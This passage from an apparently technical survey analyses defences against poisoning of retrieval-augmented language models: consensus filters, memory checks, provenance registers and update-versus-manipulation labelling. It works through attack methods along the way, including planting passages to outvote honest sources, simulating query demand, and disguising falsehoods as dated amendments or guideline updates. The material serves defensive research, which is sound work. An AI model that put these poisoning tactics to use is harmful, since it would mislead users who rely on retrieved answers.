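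The researchers tested the detector on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate new uploads. It caught every attack, compared with 4.2% for the upload classifier. The detector had a false-positive rate of 1%, and it flagged none of the 714 ordinary questions that had retrieved legitimate new content. However, it needs a record of users' questions and can act only once the documents are searchable.

The paper lists several weaknesses in the detector. An attacker could target questions that many people already ask, spread the documents over several questions, add them slowly enough that they no longer count as recent, or generate fake questions to simulate demand. The researchers didn't test the detector against any of these tactics, and they describe distinguishing real from artificial demand as an open problem.

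The paper doesn't discuss legitimate pages that almost nobody asks about, but these would seem to lack the same signal. Suppose the highway agency uploads the maintenance manual with the bridge's load limit on Monday, and on Tuesday one engineer asks for the limit. The manual is recent and only one question has retrieved it, so to the detector it looks much like a planted document. Nothing would trigger the detector until someone asked about the manual, so it would flag the manual the first time someone needed it.

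The published test provides little evidence about this risk. If each of the 714 questions retrieved only one new upload, each upload was retrieved for about 2.4 questions on average. The paper doesn't report how false positives varied with demand, so the few errors could have been mostly among the least-requested uploads.

Another detector in *Semantic Chameleon* compares how often a document appears for sensitive questions and for harmless ones. It was the best of the four detectors tested on both collections, but its F1 fell from 0.63 on Wikipedia to 0.17 on the security site. A legitimate page about recovering a locked administrator account may also appear almost only for sensitive questions.

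Holding new documents back until a check is complete doesn't solve the problem of low demand. When Xu and colleagues did this with an automatic check, clean posts became searchable after 0.6 seconds, or 6.3 seconds when the check had a backlog. Users could tolerate that delay for most purposes. Demand takes much longer to observe, because months may pass before anyone asks a second question that an obscure page answers. Nobody can retrieve the page while the system holds it back.

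### Records of where an upload came from

An operator can also check records of who supplied the text. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das argue that coordinated attacks on agents that store memories between sessions leave signs in metadata, which existing defences ignore. The proof about embeddings does not cover such records. But an honest specialist who uploads forty pages from one account in an afternoon might leave similar signs.

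The strictest rule is to admit only documents from approved sources. Pathak and Sharma calculate that this keeps false positives to 1% only if the operator already trusts at least 99% of legitimate sources. The rule also fails if an attacker takes over an approved source, so Xu and colleagues require a content check as well.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested a register of approved files on its building-rules system. The register was the most effective layer of its defence, but it can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment. Excluding one unregistered amendment did no harm in the test, but only because the system had already extracted descriptions from it, and its wording reached the model through those descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. A poisoned document could reach the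 model the same way. If the operator closed that route, the model would also lose the genuine amendment until someone registered it.

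## Whether agreement among documents shows which one is right

When neither a passage's wording nor its origin shows whether it is poisoned, a consensus filter can still compare it with the other passages and keep what most of them agree on. This works only if the majority is usually right. The majority can be wrong because an attacker planted it, or because many legitimate pages contain the same copied mistake.

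### Finding the largest group that agrees

ReliabilityRAG, a filter by Shen and colleagues, keeps the largest set of passages whose separate answers don't contradict each other. It first drops every passage to which the language model replies "I don't know". It then builds a graph with one point for each remaining passage, and links two points if a second, smaller model estimates a probability above 50% that their answers contradict each other. The passages it keeps are the largest set of points with no links between them, called a maximum independent set. With up to twenty passages, a computer can check every possible set.

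The filter treats search rank as a sign of reliability, because attackers find it harder to reach the top of the results than the bottom. But it uses rank only to choose between sets of passages that tie for largest. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the set of passages 1, 2 and 3 ties with the set of passages 1, 2 and 5, and the filter keeps the first set because passage 3 ranks above passage 5.

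The guarantee depends on the assumption that honest passages agree with one another and contradict every planted one. If the second model makes no mistakes and fewer than half the passages are planted, the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another consists of exactly the honest ones. A set with a planted passage can't contain any honest ones, so it is smaller.

Another theorem allows for mistakes. Let m be the number of honest passages, ε₁ the probability that the second model sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the probability that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires that at most a fifth of the passages are planted, and that

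ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some constants μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. The probability that a planted passage gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

The limit on ε₁ is strict. With twenty passages, four of them planted, and μ = 1/4, the theorem holds only if the second model wrongly labels fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs as contradictions, though it can miss almost a quarter of the real ones. The model that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on ordinary sentence pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. In simulations with ten passages and a false-contradiction rate of 5%, planted passages almost never got through unless there were more than about three, so the filter may still work with more mistakes than the theorem allows.

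On clean questions, the filter did little harm. With ten passages per question, it raised the accuracy of two small models on RealtimeQA from 64% to 70% and lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 77% to 76%. On Natural Questions, the small models gained two to four points and GPT-4o-mini lost less than one. Some of the gains may come from dropping the "I don't know" passages, which removes irrelevant text. When Shen and colleagues put one passage containing a malicious instruction last, Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell to 12% without the filter and to 60% with it.

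When the attacker's passage came last, most of that protection didn't depend on knowing which passages agreed. Shen and colleagues reversed half of the second model's verdicts, chosen at random, which made the verdicts completely random, and accuracy under the same attack was still 51%. With the planted passage first, accuracy was 49% without the filter, 55% with random verdicts and 68% with real ones. Random verdicts probably helped because they still make the filter discard many passages, and its tie-break favours the higher-ranked ones.

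### One correction against seven copies of an error

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the retriever returns ten passages. Seven local-history pages give 1931, a date they all copied from one guidebook. A page from the highway agency gives the correct year, 1933. The other two are about the bridge's paint and tolls.

The model replies "I don't know" to the passages on paint and tolls, so the filter drops them. Among the other eight, the second model finds seven contradictions, one between the agency's page and each of the history pages. The history pages don't contradict one another, so they form one set, while the agency's page is in a set by itself. The filter keeps the larger set, and the model answers 1931 without the correction in its input.

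Ranking the agency's page first changes nothing, because the filter compares the size of the sets before it looks at rank. The correction would survive only if the retriever had returned a single history page, making the sets equal in size. Shen and colleagues write that on questions with several valid viewpoints, their filter would favour the view of the highest-ranked documents, but under their algorithm this is true only when the sets are the same size.

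They suggest a variant that adds up weights instead of counting passages. In some of their other tests, each rank weighs 10% less than the one above it. With those weights, a correction in first place would have a weight of 1, and the seven history pages ranked just below it would have a combined weight of 4.7. For the correction to win, each rank would have to weigh only about half as much as the one above it. The top result would then outweigh all the others combined, so an attacker who reached first place would control the answer.

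For larger sets of fifty passages, Shen and colleagues use a different procedure, in which rank matters much more. It draws twenty random pairs of passages, favouring high ranks, has the model answer from each pair, and looks for the largest group of pairs whose answers agree. A planted passage was selected for 61% of questions when it ranked first and 0.8% when it ranked last. A correction ranked first might be selected about as often. But with the weights they used, in about 72% of runs the procedure would never draw a correction ranked 25th, so the model would not read it.

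The bridge example had no planted passages, so the filter trivially excluded them all as promised, but the answer was still wrong. The theorem doesn't apply either, because with eight honest passages it requires that less than 6.25% of the honest pairs contradict each other, and here seven of the 28 pairs (25%) do.

Honest sources disagree in practice. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026), a RAG system answered real patients' questions about organ transplants from different institutions' handbooks. The answer could depend on which handbook the system used, and better retrieval revealed far more disagreement than earlier estimates suggested. A filter that keeps the largest agreeing group would hide that disagreement from the patient.

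### When a majority is evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers and voters who decide independently, each with the same probability of being right. If that probability is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter's probability is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

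Three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If two of the three copy the other, all three are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. Five independent sources that are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 32% of the time, so a reader would be right more often by picking one source at random.

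The difference is much greater for a lopsided vote such as the one about the bridge. Suppose the sources are right 70% of the time and 1931 and 1933 are equally likely beforehand. If all eight pages were independent, a vote of seven to one would make the majority's date about 99% likely. If the seven pages copied one guidebook, the vote is effectively one to one, and each date is 50% likely. A filter that only counts passages can't distinguish these two cases.

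Most questions have more than two possible answers, which makes voting more reliable if errors are spread across the wrong ones. Suppose five independent sources are each right 40% of the time and otherwise choose at random among six false answers. The most common answer is then right about 60% of the time, if ties are broken at random. More generally, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) prove in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that when independent sources are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly, the most common answer is the most likely to be true as long as each source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. Copying and planting documents undo this advantage because they concentrate errors on one false answer.

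### Discounting the copies

Dong and colleagues work on truth discovery, a field of database research on how to find the true value when sources conflict. They look for copying by comparing two sources' claims about many things. Two sources that agree on true values may have got them right independently. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying, because a value can be wrong in many ways and independent sources are unlikely to make the same errors.

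Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible false values for each item, and a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. Under their formula, each true value that two sources share multiplies the odds that one copied from the other by 1.2. Each false value they share multiplies those odds by about 400, and each item on which they differ divides them by five.

The false values aren't known in advance, so the method works in rounds. It estimates which sources copy from which, uses this to discount votes, picks the winning values, and then estimates the copying again. In one example, three sources give the same value and each pair has a 40% probability of copying. The first source counts as one vote. The second counts as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, the probability that it found the value independently of the first. The third counts as 0.68², or 0.46. The total is 2.14 votes instead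 of three, close to the exact figure of 2.08.

Discounting alone wouldn't be enough for the highway agency's correction to win. Even if the method were certain that the seven history pages had copied one another, they would keep 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … votes, or about 1.25, against the agency's one, because each page might have checked the date independently. Dong and colleagues therefore also weight each source by its estimated accuracy, using the natural logarithm of nA/(1 − A), where A is the accuracy and n is the number of possible false values. If the agency were right 95% of the time and the history pages 60%, with n = 100, the agency would score about 7.5 and the history pages about 6.3 together.

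Dong and colleagues tested the method on listings from 877 online bookshops showing who wrote 1,263 computer-science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Ordinary voting gave the right author list for 71% of the books checked. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and weighting sources by accuracy as well raised it to 87%. Weighting by accuracy alone gave 79%. In a simulation with more copying, weighting by accuracy alone did worse than ordinary voting, because a source that many others copied looked accurate. RA-RAG, which also scores sources by how often they agree, runs the same risk.

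A shop being widely copied was not a sign of its quality. When Dong and colleagues used only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most, voting gave the right authors for 58% of the books.

This method is hard to use in RAG mainly because it needs the same sources to overlap on many items. An operator can learn almost nothing about copying from one question and ten passages, so they would have to compare the sources across the whole collection beforehand. Even among the bookshops, fewer than 1% of pairs had ten or more books in common. An obscure site that covers one bridge may share no other fact with the rest of the collection.

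### When planted text sets the standard

Other defences measure agreement by shared wording instead of comparing answers. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence and traced how it fails. The first layer looks for suspicious wording. The second gives each document a trust score, based 45% on its source label, 35% on how many of its words appear in the other retrieved documents, and 20% on its relevance to the question. It drops documents that score below 0.35. In the last layer, three language models from different companies answer from the remaining documents. If no two agree, the system removes the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and takes a second vote.

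Planted passages that support the same false claim share many words. Mohanty and colleagues reasoned that once these passages made up more than half of the retrieved set, they would score higher for shared wording than the genuine ones, and the system would drop the genuine passages instead. In their measurements, planted passages began to score higher at just 21% of the set on Natural Questions and 25% on HotpotQA, but not until 56% on MS MARCO. One planted passage among five retrieved makes up 20% of the set, just below the Natural Questions threshold.

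Mohanty and colleagues also corrected a claim in an earlier version of their paper that the source labels did not help suppress the poison. In their experiments, every planted document carried the label "POISONED", which gave it a source score of 0.1, while ordinary documents got 0.5. Honest documents therefore had an advantage of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 in every test. They now call this set-up unrealistic, since a system that could already identify planted documents would hardly need the defence. Even with the labels, when four of the five documents were planted, a planted document got the highest trust score on 32% of Natural Questions queries and 63% of HotpotQA queries.

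The defence cut the success rate of standard PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%, almost entirely because its first layer detected the copied question in each passage. When the researchers left the question out, all 500 planted passages got through that layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the defence made no real difference (85% and 86%).

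Mohanty and colleagues blame the worse result on the last layer, which they say discarded honest documents as the least trusted. Their separate test, which varied how many of five passages were planted, doesn't support this. When three or more were planted, the last layer discarded no honest documents on any of 100 questions, perhaps because the labels protected them. When none were planted, it discarded an honest document on 11 questions because the models disagreed for harmless reasons such as phrasing. The vote itself may have contributed to the worse result, since the two smaller models sometimes outvoted Claude when it had the right answer.

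Agreement among the three models did not show whether their answer was right. With no planted passages, agreement averaged 0.94 and the system gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time. When all five passages were planted, agreement averaged 0.96 and the system gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time. The models came from different companies, but they read the same documents, so they were not independent in the jury theorem's sense.

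### Losing a single sentence without a filter

A lone correction can also disappear in systems that have no poison filter. Many RAG systems shorten the retrieved text before the model answers, to save computing time. *KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this step, called context compression, preserves minority evidence. In 1,838 of its cases, the text contains three or four valid points about a question, some supported by long passages and the others by only one sentence each. The questions concern scientific topics or rules that differ between regions.

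A compressed text passed only if it preserved every point. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, passed on 70% of the science cases and 66% of the policy cases. GPT-5.4-mini passed on 60% and 23%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 46% and 65%. No program built specifically for compression passed on more than 12% of either. The original texts averaged only about 3,600 tokens (word fragments), far fewer than these language models can read at once, and the models were instructed to cover distinct viewpoints.

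Man and colleagues don't report a separate survival rate for the single sentences. That rate must be at least as high as the pass rate, so it was at least 66% with Gemma 4 31B, and probably higher, since some failures may have involved other points. The points in these cases don't contradict one another, unlike a correction and the error it corrects. The benchmark shows that a thinly supported fact can be lost for reasons unrelated to security, but it doesn't measure what a poison filter would remove.

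A correction that remains after compression may still not change the model's answer. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models chose between conflicting tables, such as one from a town's civil registry and one from a social media user. Repeating the same user's table made the models more likely to choose it, even though the repetition added no new source. Telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened this bias but didn't remove it. In Wang and colleagues' RAMDocs experiment, models also tended to leave out the answer with fewer supporting documents.

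### When an attacker has to outnumber the honest sources

Defenders reply that to win a vote, an attacker must get more passages into the retrieved set than the legitimate sources have. Shen and colleagues, like Choudhary and colleagues, consider it hard to take over many of the top results, because search engine developers have spent more than two decades working to resist manipulation.

This argument is good when many retrieved passages answer the question correctly and their writers found the answer independently. An attacker would then need to plant perhaps six of ten passages. But the attacker only has to outnumber the passages that contain the right answer. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that most passages don't contain it, and the search results of Shen and colleagues confirm this. The right answer appeared word for word in 26% of passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions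 and 19% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. If only one passage has the answer, two planted passages can outvote it, and one planted passage is enough if it ranks higher.

In their test with several planted passages, they avoided this difficulty by first replacing every passage that lacked the answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it. With four of ten passages planted, their filter still answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, twice as many as RobustRAG. This is useful evidence about well-covered questions, but not about answers found in only one source.

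Detecting copies makes an attack harder, but a few false sources can still succeed. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources, five of them independent, and added false sources until a chosen false value won. Even 1,000 false sources failed if they copied everything from one another. Six were enough when they copied only half of their other values and picked the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough when the source they copied was accurate about everything except the target. Falsifying five values at once took more than 700 such sources, so the method protects a whole collection much better than a single answer.

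An attacker may not need to plant many pages if honest sites repeat the claim. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines as examples of false information on the web. Once legitimate outlets have copied such a story, most pages carry the false version, and the defenders' limit on planted pages no longer helps. Nor does the limit help when the majority is wrong without any attack, as with the guidebook's date for the bridge or pages that were once correct but are now out of date.

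## Whether filters keep outdated answers in place

When a fact changes, most pages about it still give the old version for a while, although each was correct when it was written. A consensus filter removes the new fact because the old pages outnumber it. A filter that compares documents with the model's memory may also remove the new fact, because the model learned the old one in training. But a system that always accepts the newest claim will also accept a false claim that an attacker presents as news.

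### How long old pages stay in the majority

Suppose a city abolishes the toll on a bridge. Travel sites, local directories and old news pages keep listing the toll until their owners notice the change and correct them.

In illustration (b), we assume that owners are slow to revise their pages. They do so independently and at a constant rate, with a mean delay of 12 months. After t months, the share of pages with the new fact is 1 − e^(−t/12), or 8% after one month, 22% after three and 39% after six. The share reaches one half after 12 × ln 2 months, or about 8.3. Until then, a filter that keeps the majority version drops the corrected pages and leaves the toll in the answer.

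The wait is slightly longer for a filter that works on a retrieved set, because an even split gives no majority. In a random set of ten pages, at least six must be up to date, and the chance of that doesn't reach one half until about 9.5 months.

The 12-month delay is an invented figure, and the result also depends on how many pages are revised or added. If owners never revise a fifth of the pages, the new fact takes about 11.8 months to reach half of the collection. If they never revise half of the pages, it never reaches a majority. New pages that report the change shorten the wait. If five news reports about the abolition appear at once for every ten old pages, the new fact reaches half of the enlarged collection after about three and a half months. With more than ten reports for every ten old pages, it has a majority from the start, unless a redundancy filter removes the reports as copies.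 A widely reported change therefore has a good chance of passing a consensus filter, but the filter may keep out a small change announced by only one agency for most of a year.

This delay gives defenders some protection against false updates. Honest owners eventually revise their pages to match a true update, which makes it the majority answer. They don't do this for a false update, so it stays in the minority unless the attacker plants enough pages to outnumber theirs.

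### When the model remembers the old fact

The second stage of TrustRAG, a defence by Zhou and colleagues, uses the model's memory to check the passages that survive the clustering stage. The model first writes a note of fewer than fifty words on what it knows about the question, or replies that it doesn't know. It then reads the note with the retrieved passages and summarises them, under instructions to leave out passages that are irrelevant, dictate an answer or conflict with the others, and to favour the most consistent information. Finally, the model receives the summary and its note, with a warning that the outside information may not be trustworthy, and gives its best answer.

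In one of their worked examples, the question is where the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, play. A planted passage claims that the team has started playing at Levi's Stadium, a football ground. The model's note names the SAP Center, as does one of the honest passages, so the model correctly drops the planted passage for giving the wrong stadium. But if the team did move, the first page to report it would look much like the planted passage, and the model would have the same reasons to drop it.

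Another example shows how a model can check an answer against the same memory it came from. The model was asked how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. After the first stage, the only passages left were about pepper spray and a catchphrase from the show, so the summary contained nothing relevant except the model's own note. In the last step, the model rated the summary reliable partly because it was "consistent with my own knowledge". The answer, four, was correct, but an outdated answer from memory would have passed the same test.

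TrustRAG relies heavily on the model's memory. With one planted passage among five on Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 answered 82% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 9%. When Zhou and colleagues removed the memory note, accuracy fell to 50% and the attack succeeded 34% of the time. Removing the note also lowered accuracy from 82% to 64% when there was no attack. The note's benefit depends on the memory being right, as it usually is for this dataset. None of the five datasets they tested is built around recent events, so the results don't show how often the second stage rejects a genuine change.

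Some evidence is reassuring about facts the model never learned. On RAMDocs, a set of questions with conflicting documents, accuracy was only 5.8% without documents, but TrustRAG answered 39.6% correctly with Llama 3.3, compared with 32.6% for ordinary RAG. If the model replies "I don't know" in the first step, there is no remembered answer for a passage to contradict. The risk is therefore mainly to facts that have changed, such as a toll or a treatment guideline, and less to entirely new subjects.

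Astute RAG also merges the model's memory with the retrieved passages, over one or more rounds. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RealtimeQA, the set of news questions, using Qwen2.5-7B. Astute RAG answered 81.6% correctly and ordinary RAG 70.3%, so consulting memory didn't lower accuracy on these questions. However, Qwen2.5's exact training cutoff isn't public, and it isn't clear whether the events in the test came after it. If the model had already learned about them, its memory would have agreed with the correct documents, and the test wouldn't show whether consulting memory keeps outdated answers in place.

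A better guide to the risk is how often a model's memory is out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. For example, beta-blockers were once standard after a heart attack even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Given no documents, twelve models correctly answered nearly all the questions about long-settled medical reversals. On recent ones, accuracy was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 64% for Llama 3.1 8B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two sets contain different questions, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the questions are.

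When the researchers gave a model the current document, it followed the document in 97% to 100% of trials. Ordinary RAG would therefore have corrected nearly all of these errors if the retriever found the right page. A filter that always kept the model's remembered answer would have undone those corrections. For Qwen2.5-7B, that could have affected up to 39% of the recent medical questions, though fewer in practice, since some of its wrong answers were probably vague rather than outdated.

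Newer models with web search also rely on outdated information from training, even without a filter. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight of them on deaths and departures from office after each model's reported training cutoff. Anne Hidalgo, for instance, stopped being mayor of Paris in March 2026. A direct question is whether Hidalgo is still mayor, while an indirect one is which leaders of European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model, with search turned off, named the person every time.

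When asked directly and set to high reasoning effort, nearly all the systems identified at least 96.5% of the deaths. With each company's own search tool, their accuracy on indirect questions was lower by a median of 27.5 points for deaths and 15 points for departures from office. In a separate set-up that recorded every search, most of the failures on deaths happened because the agent never looked for the change. This matters for TrustRAG's first step, because a model that names the former mayor every time would write that outdated name in its note instead of replying "I don't know". The summary step would then compare the new documents with that note.

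### When the document is old and the memory is right

Checking documents against a model's memory helps when the document is the outdated one. Ahmed and colleagues gave models a single genuine but outdated document and asked questions the models had already answered correctly without documents. With a neutral heading and no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

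Across four open models and four subjects, the rates under the instruction to prefer the document over prior knowledge ranged from 17% on software to 91% on medicine. GPT-5.5 could answer most of the questions correctly on its own, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The instruction is stricter than many real systems would use, so the 30% and 37% are probably closer to ordinary practice, though still high for documents that nobody had tampered with. TrustRAG's second stage might have restored many of these answers, because the model's own answers were right, but the researchers didn't test it.

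A memory check removes outdated documents if the model learned about the change in training, but keeps outdated answers if it didn't. Memory alone can't distinguish the two cases, because that requires information about when the advice in a document stopped applying.

Publication dates are a weak substitute. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice and changed only the supposed date of the question, from one when the advice was still valid to one when it no longer was. The models seldom changed their answers. When the researchers added a statement of when the advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved much less.

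Large models can evidently apply an expiry date if given one, but few web pages carry one. Whoever wrote the old page usually did not know that the advice would change, and the notice withdrawing it tends to appear on a different page, which a consensus filter may have removed.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking documents partly by how recent they were. Each set contained two outdated documents and one current one, so a majority rule would have favoured the old advice. With the new ranking and accurate dates, the share of correct answers that turned wrong fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for two models on medicine and law. The benefit was small without dates. Attackers can put any date on a page, and wrong dates could make the ranking favour the outdated documents.

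A system can also err by treating a new version as current before it applies. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis on a system that answers questions about UK building rules, includes a small test of version handling with no attacker. The test ran on 12 September 2026, eighteen days before a set of amendments came into force, and the two larger collections already held the amended text. On each of these collections, the system presented a future rule as current in one of five scored questions. It answered correctly when asked directly whether a rule was in force, but didn't use that information when answering other questions.

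The thesis also included two questions about which official document a value belonged to. The system got both wrong on all three collections, partly by crediting a value to an older edition that contained the same number. The stored passages had no edition labels, which probably explains the confusion. Seven scored questions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a system can mix up versions even when every document is genuine. Favoring recent documents would have made the error about future rules more likely.

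### False claims presented as updates

Relaxing a filter to let new facts through also helps an attacker who presents a falsehood as a new fact. In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such false updates work against three systems designed to resolve conflicts between documents. They used 300 questions from three datasets, five models and one planted passage per question. They counted an attack as successful if the reply gave the false answer or treated it as a plausible alternative to the right one. The false updates succeeded more often than three earlier attacks in 35 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and system. Their average success rate was 9.7 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack.

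The researchers also sorted the questions by whether the answer could change. Some have answers that vary over time, such as who runs a company. Others ask about a fixed fact, such as the date of an early event, but new evidence could change the accepted answer. In the third group, the answer is fixed by definition or by the wording of the question. The table pools the three datasets, weighted by number of questions, and averages the five models.

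| Type of question | Questions | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes over time | 93 | 82% | 38% | 86% | 27% |
| Fixed, but new evidence could revise it | 84 | 69% | 43% | 68% | 36% |
| Fixed by definition or wording | 123 | 76% | 35% | 80% | 34% |

FaithfulRAG, which checks individual facts against the model's memory, gave almost no more protection than ordinary RAG. Astute RAG roughly halved the attacks' success rate, and MADAM-RAG, in which agents debate, did slightly better.

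False updates worked nearly as well on answers that can't change as on answers that do, and against MADAM-RAG they worked somewhat better on the unchanging ones. A system could therefore check whether an answer is the kind that can change, and reject claimed updates if it isn't. This would block no genuine news and would cover 123 of these 300 questions. It wouldn't help with the 93 questions whose answers do change, where a filter also risks keeping an outdated answer.

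The averages hide big differences between models. With Astute RAG on Natural Questions, false updates succeeded 71% of the time against Llama 3.3 but only 11% against GPT-5.2. The low figure is good for security, but GPT-5.2 may have rejected the updates either because they were poorly supported or because it favoured its memorized answers, in which case it would have rejected true updates too. The test didn't include the matching set of genuine updates needed to tell which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues conclude that checking for contradictions isn't enough, and that a defence should also verify whether a claimed update can be traced to a source and is valid at the time of the question.

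False official notices were even more effective in the building-regulation thesis. The thesis added three invented amendments to the collection, one of which lowered the required height of guard rails at roof edges from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. The system cited the false notice in all 18 answers and stated each time that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original rule. Most of the answers still contained the true value, labelled as the earlier requirement, so the automatic scoring marked many of them as correct, even though a builder reading them would have followed the false value. An evaluation that only checks whether the right number appears can therefore miss a successful false update.

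### Testing genuine corrections alongside poison

To test whether a filter can tell genuine corrections from planted ones, researchers have to run both through the same system. Kumar and Sahaym's *Ranking Is Not Deciding* doesn't include such a test, but two other studies come closer to one.

The building-regulation thesis tested a genuine amendment in a system with a register of approved files. Of 20 questions that depended on the amendment, the system answered 3 correctly when the amendment was absent, 17 when it was in the collection but not on the register, and 16 when it was registered. These results don't show that the filter recognised a genuine document, because the unregistered amendment bypassed the register through the extracted descriptions. Without that loophole, the score for an unregistered amendment might be closer to 3.

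*EvoTrustRAG* offers a more direct test. Nie and colleagues designed their system to work out why two documents disagree before deciding what to do with them. It labels each pair of conflicting claims as a genuine change, suspected manipulation of the first claim, suspected manipulation of the second, or unresolved. It uses only the retrieved text, without any record of who published it.

The system scores each explanation from 0 to 1. For a genuine change, it multiplies two ratings:

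genuine change = clarity of the time order × strength of the link to a specific event.

The second rating is high only if the text connects the old and new values through something concrete, such as a dated revision or a new study. A vague reference to new evidence scores low. The score for manipulation of a claim is

manipulation = 1 − average adequacy of the claim's support.

One test of support checks whether passages back the claim with varied reasoning and details or all repeat the same account. The other checks whether the claim fits related facts in the retrieved set. The system chooses the highest-scoring explanation if it scores at least 0.75 and leads the next one by at least 0.25. Otherwise, it labels the conflict unresolved.

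Nie and colleagues give the example of a drug dose for which a 2015 guideline recommends 50 mg and a 2026 guideline recommends 100 mg. To illustrate the labels with invented ratings, suppose the time order is clear (1.0) and the new guideline describes the revision that raised the dose (1.0), so genuine change scores 1.0. If the support for each dose averages 0.75, manipulation scores 0.25 on both sides, and the system accepts the change.

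Now suppose the 100 mg passages mention only "new evidence", which gives a link of 0.25, and repeat one another so closely that their support averages 0.2. Genuine change then scores 0.25 and manipulation of the 100 mg claim scores 0.8, so the system treats the new dose as suspect. If support for 100 mg averaged 0.5 instead, no explanation would reach 0.75 and the conflict would stay unresolved.

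The system then handles each conflict according to its label. For a genuine change, it keeps both values and marks the old one as historical when the question is about the current one. It moves a suspected manipulation from the main evidence to a separate record, along with the quoted passage and the label's confidence. For an unresolved conflict, it keeps both sides in the main evidence with a warning, and a final check rejects any answer that gives only one side without mentioning the conflict. When more than two values conflict, the system keeps the most confident set of mutually consistent labels and treats the other pairs as unresolved.

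Nie and colleagues tested the labels on 2,400 constructed conflicts, 600 for each label. Their system's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the four labels, was 79.1%. The best of the existing methods they adapted to the task scored 72.2%, and a language model that only chose among the four labels scored 61.8%. The system recognised 83.4% of genuine changes, so it mislabelled about one in six or left them unresolved. It mistook 7.4% of manipulations for genuine changes.

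The researchers then strengthened the attacks in stages, adding invented dates and events as well as supporting facts, and finally tuning the planted text against the system's own scoring rules. Under the strongest attack, the system mistook 16.0% of the manipulations for genuine changes, compared with 31.2% for the best of the other methods. It still gave the attacker's answer 23.1% of the time. The system clearly did better than the alternatives, but a success rate of nearly one in four is high for an attack on a question about a drug dose.

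The system did fairly little harm to legitimate documents. For 5.9% of questions, it removed at least one piece of evidence that it should have kept, compared with 8.1% for FaithfulRAG and 9.2% for Astute RAG. It also answered fewer questions, 82.7% compared with 88.5% for Astute RAG. Some of the protection therefore comes from declining to answer, though the system at least keeps both versions on record when it declines.

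Genuine corrections that include an explanation do best under this scoring. When the researchers hid dates and words that signal a revision, the share of genuine changes the system recognised fell by 5.4 points. Removing the rating for the link to an event lowered that share from 83.4% to 64.8%. A highway agency that simply replaces "toll: $3" with "toll: none" on its website gives the system very little to link the two values with, whereas a careful attacker can supply a full explanation. The conflict over the toll would probably stay unresolved, which is better than deletion because the user still learns that the sources disagree.

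The conflicts were constructed, so they don't show how common each kind is in a real collection. In the main tests, the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, extracted the facts, scored them and wrote the answers. The comparison didn't include TrustRAG or the consensus filter of Shen and colleagues, so how those two would treat the same genuine changes remains unmeasured.

If every retrieved passage supports one coherent false claim, no comparison of the passages can recover the true answer, because none of them contains it. Nie and colleagues accept this limit and report such cases separately. The same problem arises when all the passages are out of date, since they agree with one another and the system finds no conflict and skips the labelling step. In the toll example, one month after the change, a random set of ten pages would contain no corrected page about 43% of the time. *SeCon-RAG*'s comparison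 with hand-picked correct documents wouldn't help either, unless somebody had updated those documents since the change.

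## Dissenting opinions and under-represented writers

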